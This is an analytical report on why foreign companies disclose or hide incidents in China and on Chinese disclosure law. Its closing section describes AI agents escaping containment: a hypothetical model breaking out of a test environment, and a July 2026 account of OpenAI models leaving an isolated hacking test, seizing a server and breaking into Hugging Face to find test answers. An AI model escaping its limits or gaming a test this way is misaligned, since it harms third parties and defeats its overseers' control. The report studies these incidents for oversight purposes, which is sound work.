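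Researchers can measure a gap like this in cyber-attacks on American companies, because outsiders sometimes discover attacks that the victims hid. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne compared hidden attacks from 2010 to 2015 with ones that companies had announced themselves (*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). On average, a company's shares fell by 0.72% in the month after it announced an attack and by 3.56% in the month after outsiders exposed a hidden one. The researchers concluded that companies hide the more serious attacks. They also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors already think there is about a 40% chance that one has happened.

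This comparison has a selection problem. Outsiders are more likely to notice a serious attack than a minor one, so the exposed attacks would look worse even if companies hid both kinds equally often. Investors may also have been punishing companies for the concealment. The researchers addressed the investors' possible reaction to concealment by checking their result against an index of the type and amount of data stolen, but that does not solve the selection problem. Their estimate of when managers speak is more useful here. A company that expects the news to come out anyway has less to lose by speaking first, and New Zealand's officials reasoned similarly in 2008.

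Four other incidents between 2008 and 2011 show more of what makes a company speak or keep quiet.

### The Bohai Bay oil spill

On 4 June 2011 oil began seeping from the seabed near a platform in the Penglai 19-3 field, off China's north-east coast. A second leak began at another platform on 17 June. The US company ConocoPhillips ran the field and owned 49% of it, while the Chinese oil company CNOOC owned 51%. Unlike Fonterra, ConocoPhillips did not depend on a Chinese partner's managers to tell it what was happening.

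The public first heard of the spill from an anonymous microblog post on 21 June. According to Ma's *Transparency test in the Bohai Sea*, reporters who followed up got nothing from CNOOC. Southern Weekend, the newspaper that had felt unable to investigate the sick babies in July 2008, confirmed the story with other sources and published it on 30 June. CNOOC admitted the spill the next day. The State Oceanic Administration, the central regulator, held a press briefing on 5 July. ConocoPhillips faced reporters on 6 July, 32 days after the first leak.

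ConocoPhillips said it had told the authorities and CNOOC immediately. Zhou and Zhao (2011), in *Oil firm stands by leak response*, reported that both companies dismissed questions about whether they had told the public promptly. In November the regulator accused ConocoPhillips of reporting the leak late, according to UPI's *China faults ConocoPhillips for Bohai* (2011). But the regulator had itself been silent for a month. One of its directors had said in July that fishery and environmental agencies around the bay heard about the first leak after it happened, according to SHINE's *China holds US company to account for oil spill*. An official in Shandong province told Zhou and Zhao that the official's department had heard nothing until late June.

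If ConocoPhillips's account is right, it informed the regulator at once, a step that took Fonterra and New Zealand 38 days, but the regulator still waited to tell the public. Ma Jun, who directs a Chinese environmental group, wrote that the companies thought it enough to inform the authorities, and the authorities thought it enough to inform other government bodies. A partner that has told the regulator can regard its duty as done. Going public after that would also mean openly opposing the regulator's decision to wait.

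Ma also wrote that when journalists asked whether ConocoPhillips would have hidden a spill in the United States for a month, the company answered, "This incident happened in China". Ma was campaigning for more openness and quoted only that sentence, so the company may have meant something less damning, though the remark is consistent with its behaviour.

The spill was expensive for ConocoPhillips, but little of the expense can be traced to its silence. The maximum fine under China's marine environment law was 200,000 yuan, about US$31,000. Under an agreement that ConocoPhillips (2012) announced in April, the company would pay the regulator US$173 million and spend US$18 million on projects for the bay, while CNOOC would contribute US$76 million. A separate settlement set aside 1 billion yuan, about US$160 million, for fishermen. The regulator had closed the whole field in September 2011 because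 the leak continued, which cut output by 62,000 barrels a day, according to Fox Business' *ConocoPhillips, CNOOC to Pay $267M for Oil Spills*. These payments were for pollution and would probably have been required even if the spill had been announced early.

The publicity changed behaviour for a time. When another CNOOC field leaked on 12 July, the regulator announced it within 12 hours and CNOOC followed within another 12. The next day the regulator ordered ConocoPhillips to publish information about the Penglai leak. Ma believed that no Chinese government department had ever demanded this of a polluter after such an incident.

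### A damaged fuel rod at Daya Bay

Eleven years before CNN's story about Taishan, a very similar fault occurred at Daya Bay, another nuclear plant in Guangdong. On 23 May 2010 its operators noticed a small rise in radioactive iodine and noble gases in Unit 2's cooling water, probably from a tiny leak in one fuel rod. The Hong Kong utility CLP owned 25% of the plant and China Guangdong Nuclear Power, the group now called CGN, owned the rest, according to UPI's *China nuclear power plant leak exposed* (2010). CLP was not strictly a foreign partner, since Hong Kong is part of China, but it was based outside the mainland, in a city with a free press and a public anxious about the plant.

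CLP said nothing publicly for three weeks. The Hong Kong authorities sought information from CLP only after Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, asked them about the incident on 14 June, according to *Security Bureau's response to Guangdong Nuclear Power Station incident* (2010). On 15 June, CLP (2010) called Radio Free Asia's report "erroneous" and said that no radioactivity had leaked from the plant.

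CLP had a fair point about the leak. Radio Free Asia had reported high levels around the plant, but the gas was in the cooling water. CLP's silence also broke no rule. According to *Daya Bay event 'minor incident'* (2010), Hong Kong's security secretary, Ambrose Lee, told legislators that the event was too minor to trigger the arrangement for notifying the city. Taishan's operator later had the same excuse. Under such rules, a partner can stay silent about damaged fuel as long as the gas stays within its limit.

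### Google and the companies that kept quiet

In mid-December 2009, Google detected an intrusion from China in which some of its intellectual property was stolen. It disclosed the intrusion about four weeks later, on 12 January, in *A new approach to China* (2010). Google said the attackers had also tried to read the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists and had targeted at least 20 other large companies. It was notifying those companies and working with US authorities.

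Google was the victim of this incident and had no Chinese partner whose secrets it would be giving away. The evidence was on its own systems, so it could investigate and publish without anyone's consent. This makes the case a clearer test than Sanlu or Taishan of whether companies will anger Beijing when nothing else stops them from speaking.

Almost none of the other targets went public. Sullivan and Schuknecht (2019), in *Chinese Hacking Steals Billions; U.S. Businesses Turn A Blind Eye*, counted 34 other American companies that stayed silent, and wrote that most still had not admitted the attack nine years later. The reporters tracked down 11 of the 35 companies, and none would comment. A former Google official told them that when Google called one company, the company said it had been tracking the attack for months. Google wanted to name the others, but its lawyers talked it out of doing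 so.

Exposure can be accidental, as it was for Morgan Stanley. The bank told a researcher at the security firm HBGary about the attack on its systems and asked the firm to keep it secret. SC Magazine reported that the attack became public when the hacker group Anonymous broke into HBGary and published its emails, in which an engineer wrote that the attackers had hit the bank hard.

Google lost nearly half its share of China's search market after disclosing the attack, though it is hard to say how much of the loss was due to the disclosure. In the same statement, the company announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and it later redirected users to its uncensored site in Hong Kong. Its market share fell from 35.6% in 2009 to 18.9% in the second quarter of 2011, while that of its Chinese rival Baidu rose from 58.4% to 75.9%, according to Search Engine Watch's *In China,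 Baidu Continues Search Market Domination Over Google* (2011). A company that announced an intrusion and changed nothing else might have lost much less. But other companies' boards saw Google accuse China and then lose much of its business there.

### Contaminated heparin

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In 2008 American regulators discovered that someone in the Chinese supply chain had mixed crude heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that passes for heparin in standard tests. Melamine passes for protein in milk tests in much the same way.

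Scientific Protein Laboratories (SPL), a Wisconsin company, held a majority of the joint venture in Changzhou that refined the crude heparin. SPL sold the refined heparin to the drug company Baxter, which made about half of the heparin used in the United States. Strunce (2008), in *Statement of David G. Strunce*, told Congress that SPL had set up the venture partly to watch its Chinese suppliers more closely.

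SPL did not notice the contamination. Companies later tested stored samples and traced the substance back to May 2006, 20 months before anyone raised the alarm. Strunce, SPL's chief executive, said that no standard test could have caught it, which he had an obvious interest in saying. But Bart Stupak, who chaired the congressional inquiry, agreed in *The Heparin Disaster* (2008), even as he accused SPL and Baxter of failing the American public and cited inspectors' findings that the joint venture had no adequate system for checking its suppliers. SPL did not know about the contamination even though it controlled the joint venture, whereas Fonterra knew about the adulterated product at its own venture in 2008 with only three of the seven board seats.

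A children's hospital in St Louis noticed the reactions in its dialysis patients in November 2007. Missouri's health department told the federal Centers for Disease Control on 7 January 2008. Two days later the agency linked the reactions to Baxter's heparin, and Baxter began a recall on 17 January. Regulators identified the contaminant on 17 March.

By April they had counted 81 deaths associated with the drug, Stupak said, and a later congressional letter put the number at 149. GAO's *Food and Drug Administration* (2010), from the US Congress's audit office, notes that the FDA could not show that contaminated heparin had caused any particular death. Many patients were already seriously ill.

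The Chinese government refused to let American investigators run a criminal inquiry in China and denied that the heparin had been contaminated there. The Chinese drug regulator sealed some companies' stocks, which prevented at least one of them from working out which of its suppliers were to blame. Brennan (2016), in *Congressmen Slam FDA's Handling of Investigation Into Tainted Chinese Heparin*, reported that nobody had yet found the culprits. People in the industry had also known things they did not make public. In 2008 the FDA heard allegations that someone was stockpiling contaminated heparin, and a congressional committee later found internal industry emails that supported this.

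### What makes a company speak

Including Sanlu and Taishan, there are six incidents to compare.

| Incident | Who first made it public | Time from the company's knowledge to publicity | Main pressure on the company to speak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heparin, 2008 | US health agencies and Baxter | About ten days | Sick patients in the US |
| Sanlu, 2008 | Gansu's health bureau and Chinese media | 39 days | Sick babies, and local officials who refused a public recall |
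| Google, 2010 | Google | About four weeks | An attack on its own systems and users |
| Daya Bay, 2010 | Radio Free Asia | Up to 22 days | None |
| Penglai, 2011 | An anonymous microblogger | 17 days | None beyond reporting to Chinese regulators |
| Taishan, 2021 | CNN, from a leaked memo | About eight months for EDF | Framatome's need for a US permit |

Only Google chose to tell the public before somebody else did. Baxter moved quickly because its product was harming people in the United States, where the FDA could act against it. The FDA seized heparin from one company whose voluntary recall it thought inadequate. When all the victims are in China, a foreign company has no regulator like the FDA pressing it to act.

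A partner may also speak because it needs its government's help, as Fonterra and Framatome did. It then usually speaks to officials in private and hopes they will be discreet. American companies did the same over Chinese hacking. David Hickton, the chief federal prosecutor in western Pennsylvania from 2010, told Sullivan and Schuknecht that companies complained to him in "an avalanche" about losing their technology. When he asked them to join a case against the Chinese military unit responsible, they refused. He eventually persuaded five companies and the steelworkers' union, mostly because he had grown up in Pittsburgh and gone to school with many of the managers. He said the case could have included hundreds more, perhaps thousands.

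Fear of blame can push a company toward disclosure or toward silence. Fonterra had not caused the contamination, so the worst that people could accuse it of was having known and kept quiet, which gave it a reason to put its efforts on record with the embassy. ConocoPhillips ran the field that was leaking, so announcing the spill meant admitting its own failure. Framatome was somewhere between the two, because it could complain about the Chinese regulator but had made the reactor's fuel.

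### What holds companies back

Most of the people Sullivan and Schuknecht interviewed said companies stayed silent because they were making money in China and feared retaliation. James McGregor, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, said they "were afraid of China". He thought all 35 hacked companies, including Google, should have held a joint press conference, which would have put the pressure back on China. Instead, the others avoided the risk by letting Google speak alone.

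The risk of lawsuits at home also deters foreign partners from speaking up. Amir, Levi and Livne think litigation is probably the real reason companies hide cyberattacks, since lawsuits follow disclosure almost automatically. Hickton said he couldn't ask companies to be patriotic if it meant a lawsuit from their shareholders. Shared ownership adds to the deterrent, because a partner that exposes an accident may be helping to build a case against a business it partly owns.

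Staff in China face risks that executives abroad do not. Google said publicly that its executives in the United States had made the decision without the knowledge of its employees in China, presumably to protect those employees. Fonterra's directors could not be separated from Sanlu in this way because they sat on its board. Partners also risk breaking Chinese law if they pass on what they know.

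A minority shareholder can say, as Fonterra and EDF did, that the decision belongs to others. The six incidents suggest that lack of control explains less of the silence than it seems to. ConocoPhillips had operational control and was no more open than CLP, which held a 25% stake.

### How badly does China punish offence?

Companies can't know in advance how much speaking out will hurt them. The closest research is on consumer boycotts, which usually follow a political offence such as a statement on human rights or Taiwan. The Swedish National China Centre studied boycotts of foreign companies between 2008 and 2021 and found that they intensified after 2016 and peaked in 2019. According to The Japan Times (2022), the centre advised companies not to switch positions, because that usually brings harsher criticism. It also found that neither Hugo Boss, which apologised, nor Burberry, which declined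 to comment, suffered a significant fall in sales.

*International norms clash with China's consumer nationalism*, a peer-reviewed study, examined four organisations that faced boycotts between 2016 and 2021. It found that the cosmetics brand Lancôme and the airline Cathay Pacific gave in to China's demands, while the clothing chain H&M and the US National Basketball Association did not. So companies do not always yield, even when the pressure is public and backed by state media.

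The losses can still be very large. The South Korean group Lotte, which provided land for an American missile-defence system, lost around US$1.7 billion in China in 18 months, mostly by selling its shops there at a loss, according to the BBC's *Can Western brands recover from consumer backlash in China?*. But in 2019 it resumed work on a US$2.6 billion property project in Shenyang. Jörg Wuttke, then head of the European Union's chamber of commerce in China, told the BBC that Chinese anger is painful for companies "but it blows over".

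A foreign partner's treatment may depend more on whom it embarrasses than on whether it speaks up. Fonterra's sales to China nearly tripled within a year of the Sanlu scandal, so Beijing does not always punish a partner whose government brings it bad news. It helped that the warning reached Beijing privately and that the blame fell on local officials, whom the central authorities were willing to dismiss. Framatome accused a central regulator in its memo, which then became public.

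### Would Fonterra and Framatome have kept quiet?

Fonterra had reason to speak up because babies were sick, it risked being blamed, and local officials would not act. The officials' refusal seems to have mattered most, because Fonterra spoke plainly to its embassy only after Shijiazhuang had failed to order a full recall. If the city had quietly agreed to one in the first week, Fonterra would have had much less reason to involve its government, and Beijing might have learned of the melamine only from doctors in Gansu.

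For Fonterra to speak up, the harm also had to be visible. Kidney stones are so rare in babies that doctors noticed them, and Fonterra, as a part-owner, could expect someone to trace them to the formula eventually. If the contamination had caused a common illness, or one that appeared years later, Fonterra could have pressed for cleaner milk without telling anyone why.

Framatome's letter depended on its need for a permit. EDF's behavior is a rough guide to what Framatome would have done without that need. EDF had known about the damaged rods for months, but it had no reason to apply to Washington, and it said nothing in public until the story broke. CLP, which needed no permit either, behaved the same way at Daya Bay. The comparison with EDF is imperfect because Framatome knew more about the gas, perhaps much more. But if the know-how it wanted had been French, or if prosecutors had never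 indicted CGN, Framatome would probably have treated Taishan as an ordinary service job.

Fonterra and Framatome each told a government about the incident to get something only a government could provide, not to inform the public. Fonterra wanted influence over Chinese officials, and Framatome wanted a licence.

### How far six cases can go

Six incidents can show that a pressure matters, but not how often partners stay silent. All six came to light, so companies that were better at keeping secrets are missing. Five of them occurred between January 2008 and June 2011. Google and CLP also don't strictly count as foreign partners, because Google was a victim and CLP was from Hong Kong.

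The only figures that come close to a rate are about hacking. Of 35 companies, one came forward in January 2010, and Hickton persuaded five out of what he thought were hundreds to do so. Michigan Public (2013) reports that 26% of the companies that replied to a survey by the American Chamber of Commerce in China said somebody had stolen business data from their computers, while public accusations remained rare. A hacked company has its own security failures to hide, but unlike a company whose partner has had an accident, it does not have to betray a partner or admit to sharing in the harm. Foreign partners are probably not much more willing to speak about accidents, but nobody has counted how many do.

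The evidence better supports the narrower claim that, in these incidents, foreign companies that needed no outside help and had no victims at home did not volunteer what they knew to the public. Even one clear case would weaken this claim if a partner promptly and publicly reported a hidden accident in China when it had nothing to gain and could have kept quiet.

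## What may a foreign partner lawfully disclose from China now?

A foreign partner that learns of an accident in China today may report it to the Chinese authorities, and in many cases must. Telling anyone abroad carries more legal risk than it did in 2008, when someone from Fonterra China mentioned Sanlu's melamine to a New Zealand diplomat at a social function. Since then China has passed a Cybersecurity Law (2016) and a Data Security Law (2021) and widened its Counter-Espionage Law (2023). In April 2026 the State Council added two decrees aimed partly at foreign companies.

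### Sending information abroad

Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars organisations and individuals in mainland China from giving data stored there to a foreign court or law-enforcement body without official approval. "Data" means any record of information, electronic or not, according to the translation by Stanford University's DigiChina, *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021). *China's New Data Security Law Restricts Cross-Border Transfers of Data* (2021), a guide from the law firm Jones Day, notes that the article covers multinational companies in China. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to 1 million yuan, about US$150,000. If the consequences are serious, the fine can reach 5 million yuan and the company can lose its business licence. The managers responsible face fines of up to 500,000 yuan.

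Article 36 does not mention embassies, ministries or a company's own head office. It concerns stored records, so an engineer who tells a diplomat from memory what happened may not be breaking it. The law does not define "law-enforcement body", so a regulator with power to punish companies might count as one.

The law took effect on 1 September 2021, less than three months after Framatome's memo about Taishan. A supplier writing the same memo now would have to ask whether the US Department of Energy, which enforces its own export rules, counts as a law-enforcement body, and whether the gas readings were stored in China or already held in France.

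Sending some records to a head office abroad can break Chinese law. Article 31 of the Data Security Law restricts exports of "important data", which ministries and regions define in their own catalogues. The strictest rules apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning networks in fields such as energy, finance and telecommunications whose failure could endanger national security. Under Article 39 of the Cybersecurity Law, these operators must keep important data in China and pass a security assessment before sending any of it abroad, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). The export restrictions also apply to a company's internal investigations, according to the legal guide Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025).

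The Counter-Espionage Law is vaguer and its consequences are worse. Before 2023 it protected state secrets and intelligence. Article 4(3) now also protects "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests" (National People's Congress, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2023). Illegally providing such material can be espionage even if no spy agency is involved. The provider need only be an overseas organisation or someone it funds, such as a foreign company or an engineer it pays.

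The NCSC, the US government's counter-intelligence centre, warned that any document could become relevant to national security because the law leaves its terms undefined. Under Article 38, when a case may involve a crime, officials decide during the investigation whether the material was a state secret, which may be long after someone has passed it on.

But the law has changed less since 2008 than the new wording suggests. A judicial interpretation already allowed courts to punish people for passing on unmarked material if they knew, or should have known, that it concerned national security, according to A&O Shearman's *The revised PRC Counter-Espionage Law*. So Fonterra's staff ran some risk in 2008, though food contamination had a weaker connection to national security than an accident with an advanced AI system would have today.

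### The decrees of April 2026

The State Council published the first decree, number 834, on 7 April 2026, and it took effect immediately. It extends official scrutiny beyond foreign governments' measures to commercial conduct that might disrupt supply chains, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Enacts First Comprehensive Regulations on Industrial and Supply Chain Security* (2026). Article 13 forbids anyone, Chinese or foreign, from collecting information about supply chains in China in ways that break Chinese law.

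Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 changes. *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security*, by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, calls it a ban on unauthorised audits and a direct response to labour and environmental checks that foreign rules require. CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* argues that it creates no new prohibition and only connects such inquiries to the existing laws on security, data and espionage. The wording that CMS quotes, "in violation of applicable laws, regulations, and state rules", supports the narrower reading. But a foreign supplier now has one more rule to consider before investigating what a Chinese customer did with its product.

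Decree 835 concerns foreign governments that apply their laws to events in China. Xinhua's *China issues rules on countermeasures against foreign states' unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction* (2026) describes the decree's targets as foreign measures that violate international law and harm China's interests. Together the two decrees give Chinese regulators more power to retaliate against companies and individuals that follow foreign sanctions laws or orders, according to Faegre Drinker's *China Doubles Down on Anti-Foreign Sanctions Efforts to Protect Its Supply Chains*.

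CMS's *State Council Decree 835* reports that the Ministry of Justice used the decree on 19 August 2026 to declare certain measures in the European Union's foreign-subsidy investigations unlawful. The ministry could respond in the same way if a foreign regulator ordered a cloud company to hand over records of an AI incident in China. The company would then be unable to obey both governments.

### Reporting to the Chinese authorities

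Many companies must report problems inside China. Article 27 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to report incidents, and Article 24 requires suppliers of network products and services to report security flaws they find in what they supply. The National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines. The measures cover every network operator in China, including foreign ones, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). China Law Library's *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* is a full translation.

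| Who runs the network | First report goes to | Deadline | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators of critical infrastructure | The cybersecurity agency and the police | 1 hour | National agencies within half an hour, for the most serious incidents |
| Bodies under the central government | Their own cyberspace office | 2 hours | The national cyberspace agency within an hour, for the most serious incidents |
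| Everyone else | The provincial cyberspace agency | 4 hours | The national cyberspace agency within an hour |

An ordinary company's report should therefore reach Beijing within five hours, without passing through the city government. In 2008 Shijiazhuang's officials held Sanlu's report for more than five weeks. The company can send the basic facts first and the rest within 24 hours, and must submit a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident. Officials who fail to pass on reports are also liable.

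The measures mostly standardise duties that earlier laws had created, according to Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025). They depend on the operator's honesty, because the reporting deadline runs from when the operator learns of the incident, and the operator first judges whether it is serious enough to report. One threshold is a leak of more than a million people's personal information. A manager who wanted to hide an incident could rate it just below the threshold, although the measures allow heavier penalties if a late, incomplete or false report leads to significant harm.

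The measures define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or data, so some AI incidents would fall outside them. An AI agent that broke into other companies' computers would count as an incident, but a model that gave a researcher working instructions for a biological weapon during a private test probably would not, because no network was harmed.

Article 14 of the 2023 Interim Measures separately requires providers of generative AI to remove unlawful content, correct the model, and report the matter and any misuse by users to the authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, observes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic events. The Interim Measures also cover only services offered to the public, so they would not apply to an accident during training. Some companies have made their own arrangements. For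 example, the Chinese developer Z.ai told the institute that it had a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological and cyber risks.

### Alibaba Cloud and Log4j

A third set of rules covers software vulnerabilities, and the best-known penalty for late reporting involved one. Since September 2021, companies that supply network products in China have had to report security flaws in those products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in *Sleight of hand*, interpret the duty as also covering flaws in products that companies only use.

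On 24 November 2021 Chen Zhaojun, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud, told the Apache Software Foundation about a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events. The American foundation maintains Log4j, so it was best placed to fix the flaw. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology learned of the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*. Later that month the ministry suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months from a partnership for sharing information on cyber threats.

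Alibaba's offence was failing to tell the ministry promptly, though people often describe its punishment as one for telling foreigners first. The rules, which *Dragon tails* (Scott, Brackett and colleagues, 2022) reproduces in full, allowed it to tell Apache. Article 7(1) requires a supplier to notify the maker of a faulty component immediately. Article 9(7) forbids sharing information about unpublished flaws with overseas organisations, except the product's maker.

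The ministry may not have relied on these rules. An anonymous source told Scott and colleagues that the ministry had more likely used a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract. The penalty was also mild, and Scott and colleagues found no large or consistent fall in the number of flaws that Chinese researchers disclosed to foreign companies after the rules took effect, except possibly for flaws in Microsoft's products.

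The Log4j case is therefore weak evidence that China punishes companies for talking to foreigners, but good evidence that it expects to be told about problems quickly. The vulnerability rules are stricter about disclosure to anyone other than the product's maker. Article 9(6) forbids people who find flaws from publishing them during "major national events" without the police ministry's consent. Food safety stories were off limits during the 2008 Olympics under an order that officials denied giving, whereas the similar restriction on software flaws is now in a published regulation.

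Foreign companies may also hesitate to report flaws to the ministry because it must share the reports with the police and China's national cyber-emergency centre. Cary and Del Rosso found that the centre's partners included the Beijing office of a bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. They expect some recipients to use the flaws for hacking. A company whose faulty product had caused an AI incident might therefore have to describe the fault to China's intelligence services before it had a fix.

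### The consultancies and exit bans

The Chinese authorities cracked down on foreign consulting and due diligence firms in 2023. In March they closed the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for investors and business partners, and detained its five Chinese employees. In April police questioned staff at the Shanghai office of the consultancy Bain. In May state television showed raids on Capvision, which pays industry insiders to answer clients' questions, and accused it of helping foreign clients obtain sensitive information.

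All this happened before the amended Counter-Espionage Law took effect on 1 July 2023, so the authorities did not need its wider definition of espionage to act. That summer, Beijing's statistics bureau penalised Mintz for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval, taking about 10.7 million yuan (roughly US$1.5 million) in fines and confiscated income. Mintz's employees were free by March 2025, two years after the raid.

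These firms gathered information as their business, unlike a partner that learns of an accident by chance. That difference may disappear once the partner starts to investigate, because interviewing a client's staff, copying documents and sending a report to headquarters is much the same work as due diligence.

The authorities may also stop staff from leaving China. Under Article 33 of the Counter-Espionage Law, state security organs can bar anyone they suspect of espionage from leaving. They can also bar Chinese citizens whose departure might harm national security or cause major losses to national interests, even if they suspect no crime. Other laws allow exit bans in criminal and civil cases. In July 2025 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the authorities had barred Chenyue Mao, a banker at the American bank Wells Fargo, from leaving because of a criminal case. The bank suspended staff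 travel to China. Fonterra had kept one of its Sanlu directors out of China for months in 2009, when the legal risks were much smaller.

### An engineer in Shanghai

Suppose a foreign engineer in Shanghai works for a foreign-owned company that maintains servers for a Chinese AI developer. While repairing a fault, she sees logs showing that a model under test has escaped from its test environment and broken into another company's computers. The client's managers tell her they will deal with it. A week later, nobody has announced the incident.

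| Whom she might tell | An account from memory | Copies of the client's logs |
|---|---|---|
| The client's managers | Lawful, and probably a duty under her employer's contract | Lawful |
| Chinese regulators | Lawful | Probably lawful |
| Her head office abroad | Probably lawful, except for an unpublished software flaw | Doubtful, and forbidden without clearance if they contain important data |
| Her embassy or home ministry | Doubtful | Doubtful, with a serious risk under the Counter-Espionage Law |
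| Foreign police or prosecutors | Doubtful | Forbidden without approval |
| The press | Doubtful | Forbidden if they reveal security flaws in the client's network |

The reporting measures require the client to have contracts that oblige maintenance companies to notify it of incidents. Once her employer has notified the client, the legal duty to report falls mainly on the client, though her employer may have its own duty if it also runs part of the network. Article 15 of the Cybersecurity Law also gives individuals the right to report threats to the authorities, which must keep the reporting person's identity secret. This protects her less if she was the only outsider who saw the logs.

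A foreign partner's employee in China needs to be careful about what she tells her head office. A message that a client has had a serious incident and that the company should take legal advice is hard to describe as espionage. A technical account of how an AI model broke into a system is riskier. If the model exploited an unpublished flaw, Article 9(7) of China's vulnerability rules may forbid her to describe the flaw to anyone overseas except the company that makes the flawed product. That exception would cover her head office only if it were that company.

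Telling her embassy is the hardest case. An embassy or a trade ministry is not obviously a law-enforcement body, so Article 36 of the Data Security Law may not apply. But if the hacked computers belonged to a state body, or the developer worked for the military, officials could easily decide that her account concerned national security. In that case, speaking from memory would not protect her, because Article 4(3) of the Counter-Espionage Law covers intelligence and state secrets as well as documents.

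Going to the press would break further rules. Under Article 28 of the Cybersecurity Law, anyone who publishes information about intrusions must follow the national regulations, and the fine for a serious breach is up to 1 million yuan. The vulnerability rules also forbid deliberately exaggerating a flaw's dangers, an accusation officials could make against almost any alarming news story.

No foreign company received any of the penalties described above for warning someone abroad about an accident, so the table is based on the wording of the laws, not on decided cases. Even before any verdict, state security officers can inspect the engineer's laptop and phone and question her for up to 24 hours, and under Article 32 she may not refuse to give them information. The officers act as both administrative enforcers and criminal investigators, according to Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National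 Security Compliance*, so she might not know at first which kind of inquiry she faced.

Leaving China first would protect her from an exit ban, but her colleagues would still be there. Article 2 of the Data Security Law also claims jurisdiction over people abroad whose handling of data harms China's national security.

### Can the partner simply tell Beijing?

The foreign warning that mattered in 2008 went to Beijing, and no Chinese law prevents a partner from sending a similar one now. In some ways this has become easier, because a partner has an explicit right to report, a hotline to call (12387) and a promise of confidentiality. The reporting measures also allow officials to reduce or waive the penalty of a partner that is itself at fault but acted properly. Fonterra asked its embassy how the Chinese government handled local health issues. A company in its position today would not need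 such advice, at least if the problem were in a computer network. When a company or a city is hiding an incident from the central authorities, the law now favours telling Beijing more than it did in 2008.

Reporting to a Chinese regulator does much less for the public when Beijing already knows. The Data Security Law (Article 23) and the Cybersecurity Law (Article 57) require departments to release warnings relevant to the public promptly, but the departments decide what is relevant. Central regulators kept quiet for weeks about the sick babies in Gansu and the Bohai Bay spill. A partner that has reported to the regulator has met its obligation under Chinese law, and disclosing anything further may put its staff at risk.

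New Zealand's warning also came from a government that could go public if Beijing did nothing. A company reporting on its own can't apply that pressure without threatening a disclosure that may be illegal. Its home government still could, but only if the company had told it about the incident. Fonterra informally told New Zealand's government in 2008, but today its lawyers would probably advise it to ask for Chinese approval first.

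## What would a foreign cloud or data-centre operator see of an AI incident?

The engineer in Shanghai knew what had happened because she was already reading her client's logs. Most foreign operators would know much less. A company that rents out computers can see who its customers are, how many chips they use and where their traffic goes, but it doesn't normally read their files. It would miss many AI incidents, and the ones it noticed would probably look like ordinary hacking.

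### Four kinds of AI incident

In some AI incidents, a product harms the people who use it, for example when a chatbot gives a sick person dangerous advice. Users, their families and their doctors would see the harm first, as they did with Sanlu's formula. The harm might be just as hard to trace, because each household sees only its own case.

In other incidents the model works as its developer intended but a customer misuses it, perhaps to plan a cyber-attack. The developer might spot this in the customer's requests, but the victim would see only the attack.

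Someone may also steal a model by copying the files that hold its weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Unauthorised access is a milder version of the same problem. In April 2026 Anthropic was investigating a report that a group had reached its restricted Mythos model through a vendor's systems (Jungco, 2026, *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*). People disagree about whether distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, counts as theft. The US has accused the Chinese company Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model this way. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and said that distillation is common in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*).

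Finally, a developer can lose control of an agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, for example by writing and running code. The agent does something nobody asked for, outside the limits its developer set. This can happen in training or testing, before the public has heard of the model, so there may be no customers to complain. Several well-documented cases became public in 2026.

### The escaped agents of July 2026

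In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) said it had been testing the models' hacking skills in an isolated environment. The models found a way onto the internet and searched for the answers to the test.

Hugging Face was the first to publish. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, the company said that its own system for sorting security alerts had flagged the intrusion. From more than 17,000 recorded events, the company could tell that an autonomous agent was responsible, but not which model the agent was using or whose it was.

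OpenAI had received several warnings by then. According to its later technical report, an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious scanning on the research network. Staff traced this to the hacking test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July another alert led them to an internal server that the agents had taken over. OpenAI took the server offline, added restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. The next day agents began getting out again, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reported that staff "didn't notice for weeks".

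On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the break-in to its own models only on 20 July, after a new alert, when investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July, ten days after the break-in began.

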